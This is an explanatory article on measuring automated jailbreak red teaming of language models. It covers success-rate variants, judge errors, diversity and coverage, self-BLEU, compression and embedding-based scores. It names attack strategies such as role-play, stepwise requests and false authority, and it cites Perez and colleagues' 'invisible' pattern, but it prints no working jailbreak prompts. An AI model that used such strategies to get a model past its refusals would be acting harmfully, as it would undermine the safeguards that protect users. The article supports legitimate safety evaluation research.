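# Measuring the diversity and coverage of automated jailbreak attacks

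## Attack sets, success rates and what "diverse" can mean

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway, and red teaming is the deliberate search for such inputs, ideally before malicious users find them. People first did this by hand, which is slow and expensive. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) automated the search with a second language model, and automated red teaming still mostly follows its three-step loop. An attacker model writes a text, the target (the model under test) answers it, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge may be a trained classifier, another language model or a few lines of code. The loop often repeats many thousands of times; the paper's first experiment used half a million questions.

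An attack set is everything one method produces in one run or campaign. Its success rate measures how often the attacks worked, but not how many different attacks the set contains. Ten thousand successes may all be versions of one trick, in which case a developer has learned about only one weakness.

### Success per attempt and per intent

Suppose an attacker gets four harmful requests to work on. Each request is an intent, the thing an attack tries to get answered. The attacker writes five attacks for each intent, and the judge records these results:

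| Intent | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Attack 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | success | success | success | success |
| B | – | – | – | success | – |
| C | – | – | – | – | – |
| D | – | – | – | – | – |

Six of the twenty attempts succeeded, so the attack success rate (ASR) per attempt is 30%. ASR@k is the share of intents for which at least one of k attacks succeeds. The first attack succeeds for one of the four intents, so ASR@1 is 25%. At least one of the five attacks succeeds for two intents, so ASR@5 is 50%. Intent A accounts for five of the six successes, but ASR@5 would be the same if only one attack on it had succeeded.

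Papers use all of these variants. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) divides successes by attempts. *AutoPI* (2026), which deals with attacks hidden in material that AI agents read, reports only the share of scenarios broken within k attempts. Both call the result ASR. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found no standard names for the variants. They also consider the term ASR misleading, because most papers count goals reached rather than attacks that worked.

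Counting an intent as a success when any of k tries works can greatly raise the success rate. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 98% at p = 1% and k = 392. Chouldechova and colleagues critiqued a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first score came from drawing 392 answers per request and keeping the most promising, and the second came from drawing only one. The same researchers also gave plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, and got a success rate of 83% by asking fifty times with high sampling randomness.

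A large k also reduces differences in ASR. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker in three separate runs. ASR@1 was 73%, 58% and 81%, but ASR@8 was 100% in every run. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), by contrast, a larger k makes the test stricter, to weed out prompts that passed once by luck, so the rate falls as k rises. Readers therefore have to check whether a larger k raises or lowers the reported ASR.

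The judge's errors affect all of these rates. Suppose that half of the attacks on a target really succeed. If the judge catches 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of the failed ones, the measured ASR will be 60%. If those rates are 76% and 16%, it will be 46%, though the judge is right 80% of the time in both cases. Chouldechova and colleagues use this example to show how two equally safe targets can appear to differ. Repeated attacks make the problem worse, because if the judge wrongly counts a pattern as a success, every copy of the pattern adds another false success.

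### Intent, strategy and wording

Attacks can differ in intent, in strategy (the technique, such as role-play or stepwise requests) and in wording. These can vary independently. For example, someone who wants to learn how to bake bread could ask through role-play or in a series of steps, and could word either request in many ways.

A set of prompts can vary only in wording, as in "How do I bake bread?", "What are the steps for making a loaf?" and "Could you talk me through baking at home?" These share few words, but all are plain questions about the same thing. A set can also keep the same intent and vary the strategy, for example with a plain question, a request for a story in which a baker teaches an apprentice, and a conversation that asks about flour, kneading and the oven in separate messages. Or it can vary the intent and almost nothing else, by keeping the baker's story nearly word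 for word but replacing bread with bicycle repair and then with pruning roses.

So calling an attack set "diverse" is incomplete without specifying in what respect it is diverse. The three plain questions would score as varied on a measure based on shared words, but would count as only one strategy.

This happens with real attackers. *PIPETTE* (2026), another study of attacks on agents, reports that the methods it examined could satisfy their built-in diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies. If the reward and the measure of diversity are both based on wording, the measure won't reveal that the strategies are repeated.

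Variety of intent can mislead in the same way, because an attack set that spans a thousand topics will look spread out simply because the topics are. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, gave an attacker 1,000 different starting requests and plotted the attacks by similarity of meaning. An attacker trained against a fixed target used similar patterns even when the starting requests differed, and later in training its attacks gathered into a few dominant clusters. Tava avoids the problem by comparing only attacks written for the same intent, eight at a time, and then averaging over intents. The remaining spread must come from strategy or wording, though the average doesn't separate the two.

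Diversity can be measured across all the attacks or only the successful ones, and it is not always obvious from a paper which was used. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, measured diversity only among attacks whose answers passed a toxicity threshold, and repeated this for a range of thresholds. In one of their experiments, a standard attacker looked highly diverse by one measure, but few of its attacks passed the higher thresholds. The choice matters because successful attacks can be less varied than the full set from which they came, as Tava (2026) found in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*.

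### Diversity and coverage

Here, diversity means how different the attacks in a set are from each other, and coverage means how much of a stated space they reach, although people often use the two words as synonyms. Measuring diversity requires only the attacks, but measuring coverage also requires a list of what there was to find.

An attack set can have high diversity and low coverage, or the reverse. Suppose there are ten harm categories. A set of three very dissimilar attacks, each in a different category, is about as diverse as a set can be, but it covers only three of the ten. A set of two hundred attacks, twenty per category, all using the same role-play frame, covers all ten but has very little diversity of strategy. Hong and colleagues describe the first case when they explain why they did not simply make their attacker more random. They note that a small set of dissimilar attacks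 is diverse but may not cover the span of attacks that would work.

A developer wants to know what share of all effective attacks an attack set covers. Nobody has a list of all effective attacks, so nobody can compute that share. Any coverage figure is therefore relative to a substitute, usually a predefined set of categories, and does not account for attacks outside those categories.

*AutoPI* measures both coverage and how much successful attacks differ from each other. Coverage is the number of distinct techniques among an attacker's successes, so an attacker that breaks many scenarios with one technique has a high ASR but low coverage. The second measure is the average difference in techniques between two successful attacks, which is 0 if every success uses the same techniques and 1 if no two successes share any. A single lucky success with a rare technique adds one to coverage but barely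 changes the average. Coverage also tends to grow with the number of successes, so *AutoPI* compares attackers at equal sample sizes.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

Many attackers are trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to do whatever earned a reward. If the reward is for success alone, the tenth copy of a working attack earns as much as the first. According to Hong and colleagues, training then reinforces the few attacks that worked early, and nothing pushes the attacker to look for others that would work equally well. Small changes to a successful attack are also relatively likely to work. In Tava's tracing study, attacks close to earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks close to earlier failures. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also reports that attacker diversity collapsed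 in training, and that two recent techniques meant to prevent this kind of collapse did not solve the problem.

The best-known example of an attacker that succeeds by repeating itself comes from Perez and colleagues. They trained attackers to elicit offensive replies from a chatbot, with a penalty for diverging from the language model they started from, and varied the penalty's strength. With the weakest penalty, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", because asking a chatbot what it would do if it were invisible tends to elicit an offensive reply.

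### The effective number

A figure like 78% is vivid, but it describes only the most common pattern, and someone has to notice the word before they can calculate it. A more general approach is to sort the attacks into types and then measure how many types there really are.

Take ten successful attacks: seven use role-play, and stepwise requests, translation and false claims of authority account for one each. The shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. "Four strategies" is correct, but it gives a strategy that turned up once the same standing as one that turned up seven times. The effective number is the number of equally common types that would give the same diversity as the uneven mix observed. It has three usual forms:

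- The plain count ignores the shares and gives 4.
- The exponential of the entropy uses H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of each type. Here H is 0.94, and e^0.94 is about 2.6.
- The inverse of the summed squared shares is 1 / (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9.

If the four strategies were equally common, all three measures would give 4, and the gap between them shows how uneven the mix is. The measures come from ecology, where the types are species and the measures are called Hill numbers. All three follow from one formula, (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q)), with q set to 0, 1 (as a limit) and 2. As *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* explains, q sets how strongly the measure responds to abundance, and at q = 2 rare types hardly count. *BeDivFuzz* (2022) brought these measures into software testing, and interprets the entropy form (q = 1) as the number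 of "typical" types and the squared form (q = 2) as the number of "common" or dominant types.

Effective numbers are easier to interpret than the entropy itself because they double when two collections with the same distribution but no types in common are pooled. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* calls this the replication principle. Other indices don't obey it. The Gini–Simpson index, the chance that two randomly drawn items belong to different types, rises only from 0.90 for ten equally common types to 0.95 for twenty. *ASPIRE* (2026) reports this index for the categories of its successful attacks, along with normalised entropy (entropy as a fraction of its maximum). A reader can convert both to effective numbers. One divided by (1 − Gini–Simpson) gives the squared form, and the number of categories raised to the power of the normalised entropy gives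 the entropy form.

Real data are messier than seven, one, one and one. Tava sorted successful attacks into seven families of strategy and published the shares, pooled over the three training runs. They work out as follows:

| | Untrained attacker | First three training batches | Last three training batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 20 | 541 | 5,616 |
| Largest family | 65% | 53% | 63% |
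| Plain count | 3 | 7 | at least 6 |
| Exponential of entropy | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Inverse of summed squares | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

The plain count barely changes between the early and late batches, while the other two forms fall by about a fifth, even though the late batches have ten times as many successes and so more chances for a rare family to appear. The untrained attacker seems the least varied, but I would not put weight on that, because it had only 20 successes and they came from a different, smaller set of intents.

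Pooling the runs also hides differences between them. At the end of training, one run had 79% of its successes in a single family, while another had spread them over four. The squared form gives roughly 1.6 strategies for the first run and 3.9 for the second, and the pooled figure doesn't describe either run.

Tava's software labeled each attack with the family whose short description it most resembled, so an attack that combined two techniques still got one label. No effective number could exceed the number of labels available. Hill numbers also don't account for how different the types are, so two styles of fiction listed as separate types add as much diversity as fiction and encryption.

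## Word overlap: self-BLEU and related scores

Word-overlap scores compare the wording of each attack with the wording of the others. Unlike an effective number, they don't need a list of attack types or a way to sort attacks into them. Of these scores, red-teaming papers tend to report self-BLEU. It adapts BLEU, an older score for machine translation, and has most of the same quirks.

### BLEU, step by step

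*Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed a way to grade translations automatically. BLEU measures how much of a candidate text also occurs in one or more reference texts, which for translation are written by human translators. It counts shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words.

For example, the candidate "tell me a story about a dragon" contains six bigrams (2-grams): "tell me", "me a", "a story", "story about", "about a" and "a dragon". All but the last occur in the reference "tell me a story about a pirate", so the bigram precision is 5/6, or 0.83.

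Repeating a word that occurs in the reference can inflate simple precision. For example, a candidate made up of the word "a" seven times would get a perfect 1-gram precision. BLEU therefore clips the counts, so an n-gram is counted at most as often as it occurs in any single reference. The pirate request contains "a" twice, so the candidate's clipped precision is 2/7.

BLEU then combines the precisions for several values of n, typically up to four, according to *N-Gram Matching Metrics*, a reference page on translation scores. For the dragon request, the four precisions are 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4. Their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is 0.81. If any precision is zero, the mean is also zero unless the software substitutes a small positive number, and implementations differ on this.

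The last step is a brevity penalty, without which the one-word candidate "tell" would score perfectly. If the candidate has c words and the reference has r, the penalty BP is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) when the candidate is shorter. In full:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the clipped precision for n-grams of length n. Both story requests have seven words, so BP is 1 and the score stays at 0.81.

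Now compare "describe a dragon in a tale" with the dragon request. It has five bigrams, and only "a dragon" occurs in the other text, so the bigram precision is 1/5. The two texts share no run of three words, so BLEU up to n = 4 is zero. Yet they ask for the same thing. The pirate request asks for a different story and counts as a near-copy, while the paraphrase counts as new. (Embeddings, the subject of the next section, can recognise many paraphrases.)

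### Self-BLEU

*Texygen* (2018), a platform for comparing text generators, introduced self-BLEU to measure the variety of a generator's output. Ordinary BLEU can't do that, because a generator that endlessly repeats one sentence from the reference texts gets a perfect score. Self-BLEU takes each text in a set V as the candidate, uses all the other texts as references, and averages the results:

Self-BLEU(V) = average over t in V of BLEU(t, V without t)

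A lower score means more varied wording. With bigram precision alone, scoring each story request against the other two gives 5/6 for the pirate request, 1/5 for the paraphrase and 6/6 for the dragon request. The dragon request scores 6/6 because five of its bigrams occur in the pirate request and the sixth, "a dragon", occurs in the paraphrase. The average is 0.68.

### One name, several quantities

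Some papers depart from this definition. Perez and colleagues took 2,598 questions from each attacker, compared each question with 1,000 sampled from the same set, and reported the maximum BLEU. Hong and colleagues averaged self-BLEU over n from 2 to 5 and subtracted the result from one, so a higher score means more diversity. *Be a Multitude to Itself* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages the score over n from 1 to 5 and over pairs of prompts. *PersonaTeaming* also compares prompts in pairs, but uses only single words and reports one minus the overlap.

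These choices matter even for three short sentences. Here are five ways to calculate the overlap between the story requests, using clipped precision without the brevity penalty:

| Calculation | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Single words, one pair at a time | 0.54 |
| Single words, each text against both others | 0.79 |
| Bigrams, each text against both others | 0.68 |
| Bigrams, each text against the closest other | 0.62 |
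| Five-word runs, each text against both others | 0.44 |

Published scores can look comparable when they are not. The next table adds a score from *VERA-V* (Liao, Lochab and Zhang, 2026), which attacked models that read images as well as text. The last column puts all four scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower means more varied.

| Source | What the score is | Printed score | As overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
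| Perez and colleagues, large attacker without further training | Maximum BLEU against 1,000 sampled questions | 42.3 | 0.42 |
| Li and colleagues, first stage of their method | Average over n = 1 to 5, in pairs | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| *PersonaTeaming*, baseline without personas | One minus single-word overlap, in pairs | 0.592 | 0.41 |
| Liao and colleagues, text prompts | Self-BLEU | 0.443 | 0.44 |

The table doesn't show that the four attackers are about equally varied, because its scores measure different things. In one case, a typical pair of prompts shares two-fifths of its words, while in another, a question matches its nearest neighbour among a thousand at 0.42. The attacks also differ in purpose and length. Only comparisons within one paper that uses the same calculation for every method are very informative.

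Readers even need to check whether a higher score means more or less diversity. Li and colleagues report overlap in a column labelled diversity, with an arrow showing that lower is better. Hong and colleagues describe an average over four values of n, but their printed formula adds the four scores without dividing by four, so it could give a "diversity" as low as −3. Someone who reimplements a score from the formula alone may not reproduce the published values.

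### The choice of n

With n = 1, much of the overlap comes from common words. "Describe a dragon in a tale" and "tell me a story about a pirate" share only the word "a", which occurs twice in each and gives a precision of 2/6. A shared vocabulary also raises the overlap score when the sentences differ. In *PersonaTeaming*, prompts rewritten in the voice of one fixed expert had diversity scores of 0.580 or 0.553, depending on the expert, compared with 0.592 for the baseline. *PersonaTeaming* attributes the lower scores to elements shared by all prompts written for the same persona.

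With large n, by contrast, light editing can make a copy look much more original, because changing one word in the middle of a text breaks up to five five-word runs.

*Texygen* shows how much self-BLEU can depend on the choice of n. For six text generators of the time, scores ranged from 0.916 to 0.966 at n = 2, which makes the generators look almost the same, but from 0.408 to 0.780 at n = 5. The ranking also changed. TextGAN was the fourth most repetitive of the six at n = 2 but the most repetitive at n = 3.

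A larger test comes from Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*. They ran 12 jailbreak methods on 59 small language models and ranked the models by the self-BLEU of their answers, using n = 3. Then they repeated the ranking with other values of n and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical:

| Compared with n = 3 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
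|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.852 | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.930 |

Neighbouring values of n give nearly the same ranking of models, but single words (n = 1) give a noticeably different one. Models moved an average of 11.1 places out of 59 between n = 1 and n = 5. The paper states that the correlation is at least 0.97 for every n from 2 upwards, but the value it reports for n = 5 is lower.

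This result is reassuring about rankings but not about absolute scores. It also may not carry over to attacks, because Wang and colleagues scored the targets' responses to successful attacks. Some of the small models kept repeating themselves, which made them easy to rank at any n, but differences between attack sets may be subtler. The paper lists self-BLEU as a measure of semantic diversity, although the calculation uses only the words.

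### Larger sets look less diverse

In the story example, the dragon request had a bigram precision of 5/6 against the pirate request alone. Adding the paraphrase as a second reference raised the precision to 6/6, because the only bigram the paraphrase shares with the dragon request is the one missing from the pirate request. The dragon request therefore gets full precision even though neither of the other texts repeats it in full.

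Adding a text to a set never lowers the clipped precision of the texts already in it. Clipping limits the credit for an n-gram to its highest count in any one reference, and a new reference can only raise that limit or leave it unchanged. Full BLEU can occasionally fall, because a new reference may change the length used in the brevity penalty. Taking the maximum over single references, as Perez and colleagues did, has the same problem, since the closest of a thousand texts is at least as close as the closest of the first hundred. Averaging over pairs avoids it, because each comparison uses only one reference regardless of the size of the set.

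Self-BLEU usually rises with the number of texts, so it penalises attackers that find more successful attacks. Suppose two attackers draw from the same mixture of attacks, and one finds 200 successes while the other finds 5,000. The second will usually have the higher self-BLEU and look more repetitive, only because each of its attacks is compared with about 25 times as many texts.

Older figures are hard to correct for this because the number of texts is not always clear. For example, *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) reports that it is unclear how many sentences *Texygen* used to calculate its scores. The 2019 paper used 1,000 sentences and compared each with the other 999.

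Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, set out a remedy. Their methods found different numbers of successful attacks within the same budget of queries, so they fixed the size of the sets before comparing them. Their score is the average self-BLEU over all subsets W of k texts:

Self-BLEU⁽ᵏ⁾(V) = average over subsets W of V with k texts of Self-BLEU(W)

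There are too many subsets to score them all. Lee and colleagues describe drawing one at random as the common workaround, but the estimate then depends on which subset is drawn. They drew 100 subsets and averaged the results. Hong and colleagues did the same, with 100 subsets of 100 attacks each.

The estimator makes sets of different sizes comparable, but the result still depends on k. Drawing more subsets reduces the random error but not this dependence. Two papers that use different values of k will report different scores even if everything else is the same.

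A small k can also hide duplication. Suppose 10,000 attacks consist of 5,000 different texts, each present twice. Self-BLEU on the full set is 1, because every attack has an exact copy among its references. In a random subset of 100, only about one attack on average has its copy present, so the duplication barely affects the score. The score instead measures how alike typical attacks are, which is useful for detecting an attacker that has settled on a single pattern. It will not reveal many small groups of copies, which need a separate search for near-duplicates.

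### Text length

Length affects overlap too, and not always in the same direction.

A longer reference has more n-grams to match, so it can raise the measured overlap of an unchanged paraphrase. If the dragon request is extended to "tell me a story about a dragon who lives in a castle", the paraphrase "describe a dragon in a tale" shares two of its five bigrams with it, "a dragon" and "in a", instead of one, which doubles the overlap.

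The brevity penalty can have the opposite effect. The short dragon request is word for word the beginning of the extended one, so all its precisions are 1. But it has 7 words against 12, so the penalty lowers its BLEU score to e^(1 − 12/7), or 0.49. When the extended request is scored against the short one, there is no penalty, but the five added words reduce the precisions and BLEU is 0.52. Either way, adding five words to the end of the request makes it look about half different. A set of attacks compared in pairs can therefore look diverse because its texts vary in length. The penalty matters less with many references, since BLEU usually uses the reference closest in length and a large set will often contain one of similar length.

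Passages that every attack shares also distort the scores. Adding "please keep it short" to both the original dragon request and the paraphrase raises the paraphrase's bigram precision from 1/5 to 4/9. The same happens when attacks quote the harmful request verbatim, as attacks built from fixed templates often do. A long request inflates the overlap among attacks on the same intent, even if their strategies have little in common.

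A reader comparing two methods on self-BLEU should look for the average length of their attacks. If one method writes single questions and the other writes pages of role-play, the difference in scores may be poor evidence of a difference in variety. Cutting every text to the same number of words removes the difference in length but discards the end of the longer attacks.

### Other counts of words and n-grams

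Several scores related to self-BLEU treat the whole set of attacks as one pool of text instead of comparing attacks with each other. Perez and colleagues calculated three of these scores as a check on self-BLEU, and for their large attacker, all three ranked the methods in the same order as self-BLEU did.

- The share of unique n-grams is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. The dragon and pirate requests contain twelve bigrams between them, of which seven are different, so the share is 58%.
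- N-gram entropy is the entropy from the previous section, with n-grams as the types. It is high when the text spreads evenly over many n-grams.
- The Zipf coefficient describes how steeply word frequencies fall from the most common word to the rarest. It assumes that the word at rank r has a frequency proportional to 1/r^s and finds the s that fits best. A higher s means that a few words dominate, so lower is more diverse.

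Entropy is easier to interpret as an effective number of n-grams. In Perez and colleagues' results, entropy was 9.20 for the large attacker without further training and 6.81 for the version that kept asking about being invisible. If those are natural logarithms, as their size suggests, the effective number fell from about 9,900 to about 900. This number still counts fragments of wording, so 900 equally common n-grams could come from a handful of questions or from dozens.

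The pooled scores also depend on the number and length of the texts. The share of unique n-grams tends to fall as text is added, because common phrases recur. "Tell me a story about a dragon" has six different words out of seven, or 86%. Adding "who lives in a castle" makes it ten out of twelve, or 83%, and the share keeps falling over thousands of texts. Perez and colleagues took the same number of questions from every method, which controls for the number of texts but not for their length.

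### Compression

File compression programs store repeated passages only once, so a repetitive set of texts shrinks more than a varied one. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses this idea to score the variety of arguments that models generate about values. Its compression ratio is the length of the original text divided by its length after compression with gzip. A ratio of 4 means that the text shrank to a quarter of its size, and a higher ratio means more repetition.

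Gzip is attractive because it is faster than pairwise scores. It passes through the text once, whereas a pairwise score has to compare about 50 million pairs for ten thousand attacks. According to *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, pairwise scores can be impractically slow even for a few hundred texts.

Gzip is fast, but it searches for repeats only within the preceding 32 kilobytes, roughly five thousand words of English, so two identical attacks at opposite ends of a long file save no space. The compression ratio therefore depends on the order of the attacks, and sorting a file so that similar attacks are adjacent can raise the ratio without changing the set. Fixing both the amount of text and the order, or shuffling several times and averaging, would make comparisons fairer.

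*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared existing scores on English texts and found that compression captures much the same information as slower measures of n-gram overlap. It recommends reporting three scores together: the compression ratio, self-BLEU, and self-repetition, which measures how often long n-grams recur across texts. The three correlate only weakly, so a set of texts may look diverse on one and repetitive on another, which is a reason not to rely on self-BLEU alone. However, the paper did not test the scores on jailbreak attacks, and all three respond to an attack's wording rather than its strategy.

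### Overlap with the attacker's own instructions

An attacker model usually works from a long instruction that describes the task, and it might copy phrases from that instruction. Liao and colleagues tested for this with BLEU-to-template, the BLEU score of the generated prompts against the attacker's system prompt. The score was 0.0001 both for prompts rendered as text in a picture and for prompts sent to an image generator, and they conclude that the attacker doesn't just copy its instructions.

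That may well be right, but the brevity penalty alone can produce such a small number. If the software scores a 50-word attack against a 500-word instruction in the standard way, the penalty is e^(1 − 500/50), or about 0.0001. An attack copied word for word from the instruction would then get the same score as the one reported. The precisions before the penalty, or the longest run of words the two texts share, would be much better evidence of whether the attack was copied.

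BLEU-to-template also compares each attack only with the instructions, not with the other attacks. An attacker that wrote one original sentence and repeated it a hundred times would therefore score close to zero on BLEU-to-template but 1 on self-BLEU.

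## Distance between sentence embeddings

Embedding distance is meant to detect paraphrases that word overlap misses, such as "describe a dragon in a tale" for "tell me a story about a dragon". A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a common choice in this field, produces 384 numbers per text, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large produces 3,072.

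Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Embedding distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so two identical texts have a distance of 0.

### Mean pairwise distance

The usual score for a whole attack set is the average distance over all pairs. For n attacks with vectors e₁ to eₙ:

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

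Suppose an encoder gave the dragon request the vector (1, 0), its paraphrase (0.96, 0.28) and a question about baking bread (0, 1). The three distances would be 0.04, 1 and 0.72, and D would be their average, 0.59. (Real vectors are much longer, but the calculation is the same.)

Papers don't all use the same scale. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides each distance by two to keep it between 0 and 1, so a distance of 0.25 in that paper would be 0.5 in the formula above.

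Unlike self-BLEU, this average doesn't tend to rise or fall as the set grows. But Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that it becomes less sensitive as diversity increases. If a large set consists of m equally common types that are entirely unlike each other, D is about 1 − 1/m, which is the Gini–Simpson index again and barely changes once m is large.

Sets of attacks that are arranged very differently can also have almost the same average distance. Suppose 100 attacks form two clusters of 50, with a distance of 0 within each cluster and 1 between them. Of the 4,950 pairs, 2,500 join the two clusters, so D is 2,500 / 4,950, or about 0.505. If 100 attacks are instead all 0.5 apart, D is 0.5. The first set scores slightly higher, even though it contains only two attacks, each repeated 50 times, and the second contains no repeats.

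### Nearest neighbours and the Vendi score

Nearest-neighbour distance is the average distance from each attack to the most similar other attack. It separates these two sets, scoring 0 for the two clusters and 0.5 for the second set. It detects copies well but is a poor measure of range, because fifty unrelated attacks, each present twice, also score 0. Like the maximum BLEU that Perez and colleagues used, it also tends to make larger sets look less diverse.

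Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score is an effective number that needs no list of types. It starts from the similarity matrix K, a table with one row and one column per attack, in which each entry is the similarity of two attacks. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ are never negative and add up to one, so they can play the part that the shares of types play in an ordinary effective number:

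Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Each eigenvalue is roughly the share of the set that lies along one independent direction. In the two-cluster set, K consists of two blocks of ones, and K/n has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and 98 of zero, so the entropy is ln 2 and the Vendi score is exactly 2. In the set where all distances are 0.5, one eigenvalue is 0.505, which reflects what all the attacks have in common, and the other 99 are 0.005 each. The entropy is then 2.97 and the Vendi score is about 19.

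| Set of 100 attacks | Mean pairwise distance | Mean nearest-neighbour distance | Vendi score | Vendi score of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tight clusters of 50 | 0.505 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All 0.5 apart | 0.500 | 0.5 | 19.4 | 3.9 |
| Fifty unrelated attacks, each present twice | 0.990 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The last column uses the inverse of the summed squared eigenvalues. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the whole family of Hill numbers, including this one, and the choice of order can matter a lot. For the middle set, 19.4 and 3.9 are both legitimate counts of the different attacks. Higher orders give less weight to the many small differences between attacks and more to the large feature they share.

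Two properties of the Vendi score matter when comparing attackers. First, it depends on the size of the set. A set of 200 attacks that are all 0.5 apart scores about 28, although D is still 0.5. Second, with plain cosine similarity, the score can't exceed the number of embedding dimensions, because K has at most that many nonzero eigenvalues. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 384 dimensions, so ten thousand attacks embedded with it can't score more than 384, however varied they are.

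Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 such measures on sets of 10,000 items whose diversity they controlled. In one series the number of categories rose from 10 to 50, in another the categories became more evenly filled, and in a third they became less alike. They then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly by diversity. On sentences from Wikipedia, mean pairwise distance did about half as well as it had on simulated vectors. Average rank correlations were 0.88 for Graph Entropy, which first links the embeddings into a graph, 0.82 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.77 for the Vendi score. Su and colleagues' first recommendation is to avoid mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure.

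That advice probably applies to attacks too, but the categories in the Wikipedia test were topics, so a measure did well if it followed the number and spread of topics. An attack's topic is largely its intent, and a measure that follows intent closely may detect little of the variation in strategy.

### The embedding mostly records the intent

Song and colleagues tested how much each of the two contributes. They took 50 intents from AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests, and combined them with five strategies from one published taxonomy (Déjà Vu) and nine from another (PAP). A language model wrote an attack for each combination. The researchers then embedded the attacks with two encoders and averaged the cosine similarity of pairs that shared the intent, the strategy or both:

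| Taxonomy | Encoder | Same intent, same strategy | Same intent, different strategy | Different intent, same strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Déjà Vu | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.347 |
| Déjà Vu | text-embedding-3-large | 0.684 | 0.595 | 0.401 |
| PAP | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.705 | 0.607 | 0.392 |
| PAP | text-embedding-3-large | 0.682 | 0.553 | 0.388 |

Changing the strategy lowers the similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing the intent lowers it by 0.28 to 0.37, two to five times as much.

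Pooling attacks on many intents can make average distance a misleading measure of how varied an attacker's strategies are. Based on these figures, an attacker that uses one strategy for everything would have an average distance of 0.60 to 0.65 between attacks on different intents, while one that tries a different strategy every time on a single intent would get only 0.35 to 0.45. The first attacker would look far more diverse only because its attacks are about different topics.

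The exact ratio is only a rough estimate, because one model wrote all the attacks and may have expressed some strategies weakly. Strategies that change the text more drastically, such as encoding it, might also move the vectors further. Still, the direction of the result is expected from encoders trained to put texts about the same thing close together.

### Comparing attacks on the same intent

The simplest remedy is to compare only attacks with the same intent and then average over intents, as Tava does. Song and colleagues call this the "within" score. Their "across" score pools all attacks, and in practice almost every pair it compares has different intents. With ten attacks on each of AdvBench's 520 requests, fewer than one pair in 500 shares an intent.

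Within-intent scores have a limitation too: they can't detect templates reused across intents. Suppose an attacker applies the same ten templates to every request. Its attacks on any one intent vary a good deal, so the within-intent score is high, but it would be just as high if the attacker wrote ten new attacks for each request. Detecting the reuse requires comparing attacks across intents, after somehow removing the intent from the vectors.

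Nearest-neighbour distance may be less affected by the confound than average distance is, because an attack's closest neighbour in a pooled set will usually be another attack on the same intent. For the same reason, it will usually miss a template that recurs across intents.

### Subtracting the seed prompt

Some attackers start from a seed prompt, usually a plain harmful request, and rewrite it. In *Persona Teaming*, an earlier version of *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the seeds to measure how varied the rewriting was. They subtracted the seed's vector from the vector of each successful attack to get a vector for the change, then averaged the straight-line distance between all pairs of changes. Despite its name, the resulting score, Distance_Seed, measures how much the changes differ from each other rather than how far attacks are from their seeds. For a companion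 score, Distance_Nearest, they subtracted the vector of the most similar failed prompt instead, to isolate whatever turned a failure into a success.

These scores can disagree with measures of word overlap. When Deng and colleagues rewrote prompts in the voice of a political strategist, self-BLEU diversity fell from 0.61 to 0.49, but Distance_Seed barely changed, from 1.65 to 1.66. With a stay-at-home mother as the persona, self-BLEU diversity hardly changed (0.60) and Distance_Seed rose to 1.85. The differences are small compared with the margins of 0.20 to 0.26 reported with each value. The 2026 version of *PersonaTeaming* reports the same pattern for expert personas over six targets, and cites the unchanged Distance_Seed as confirmation that the attacks are still novel enough.

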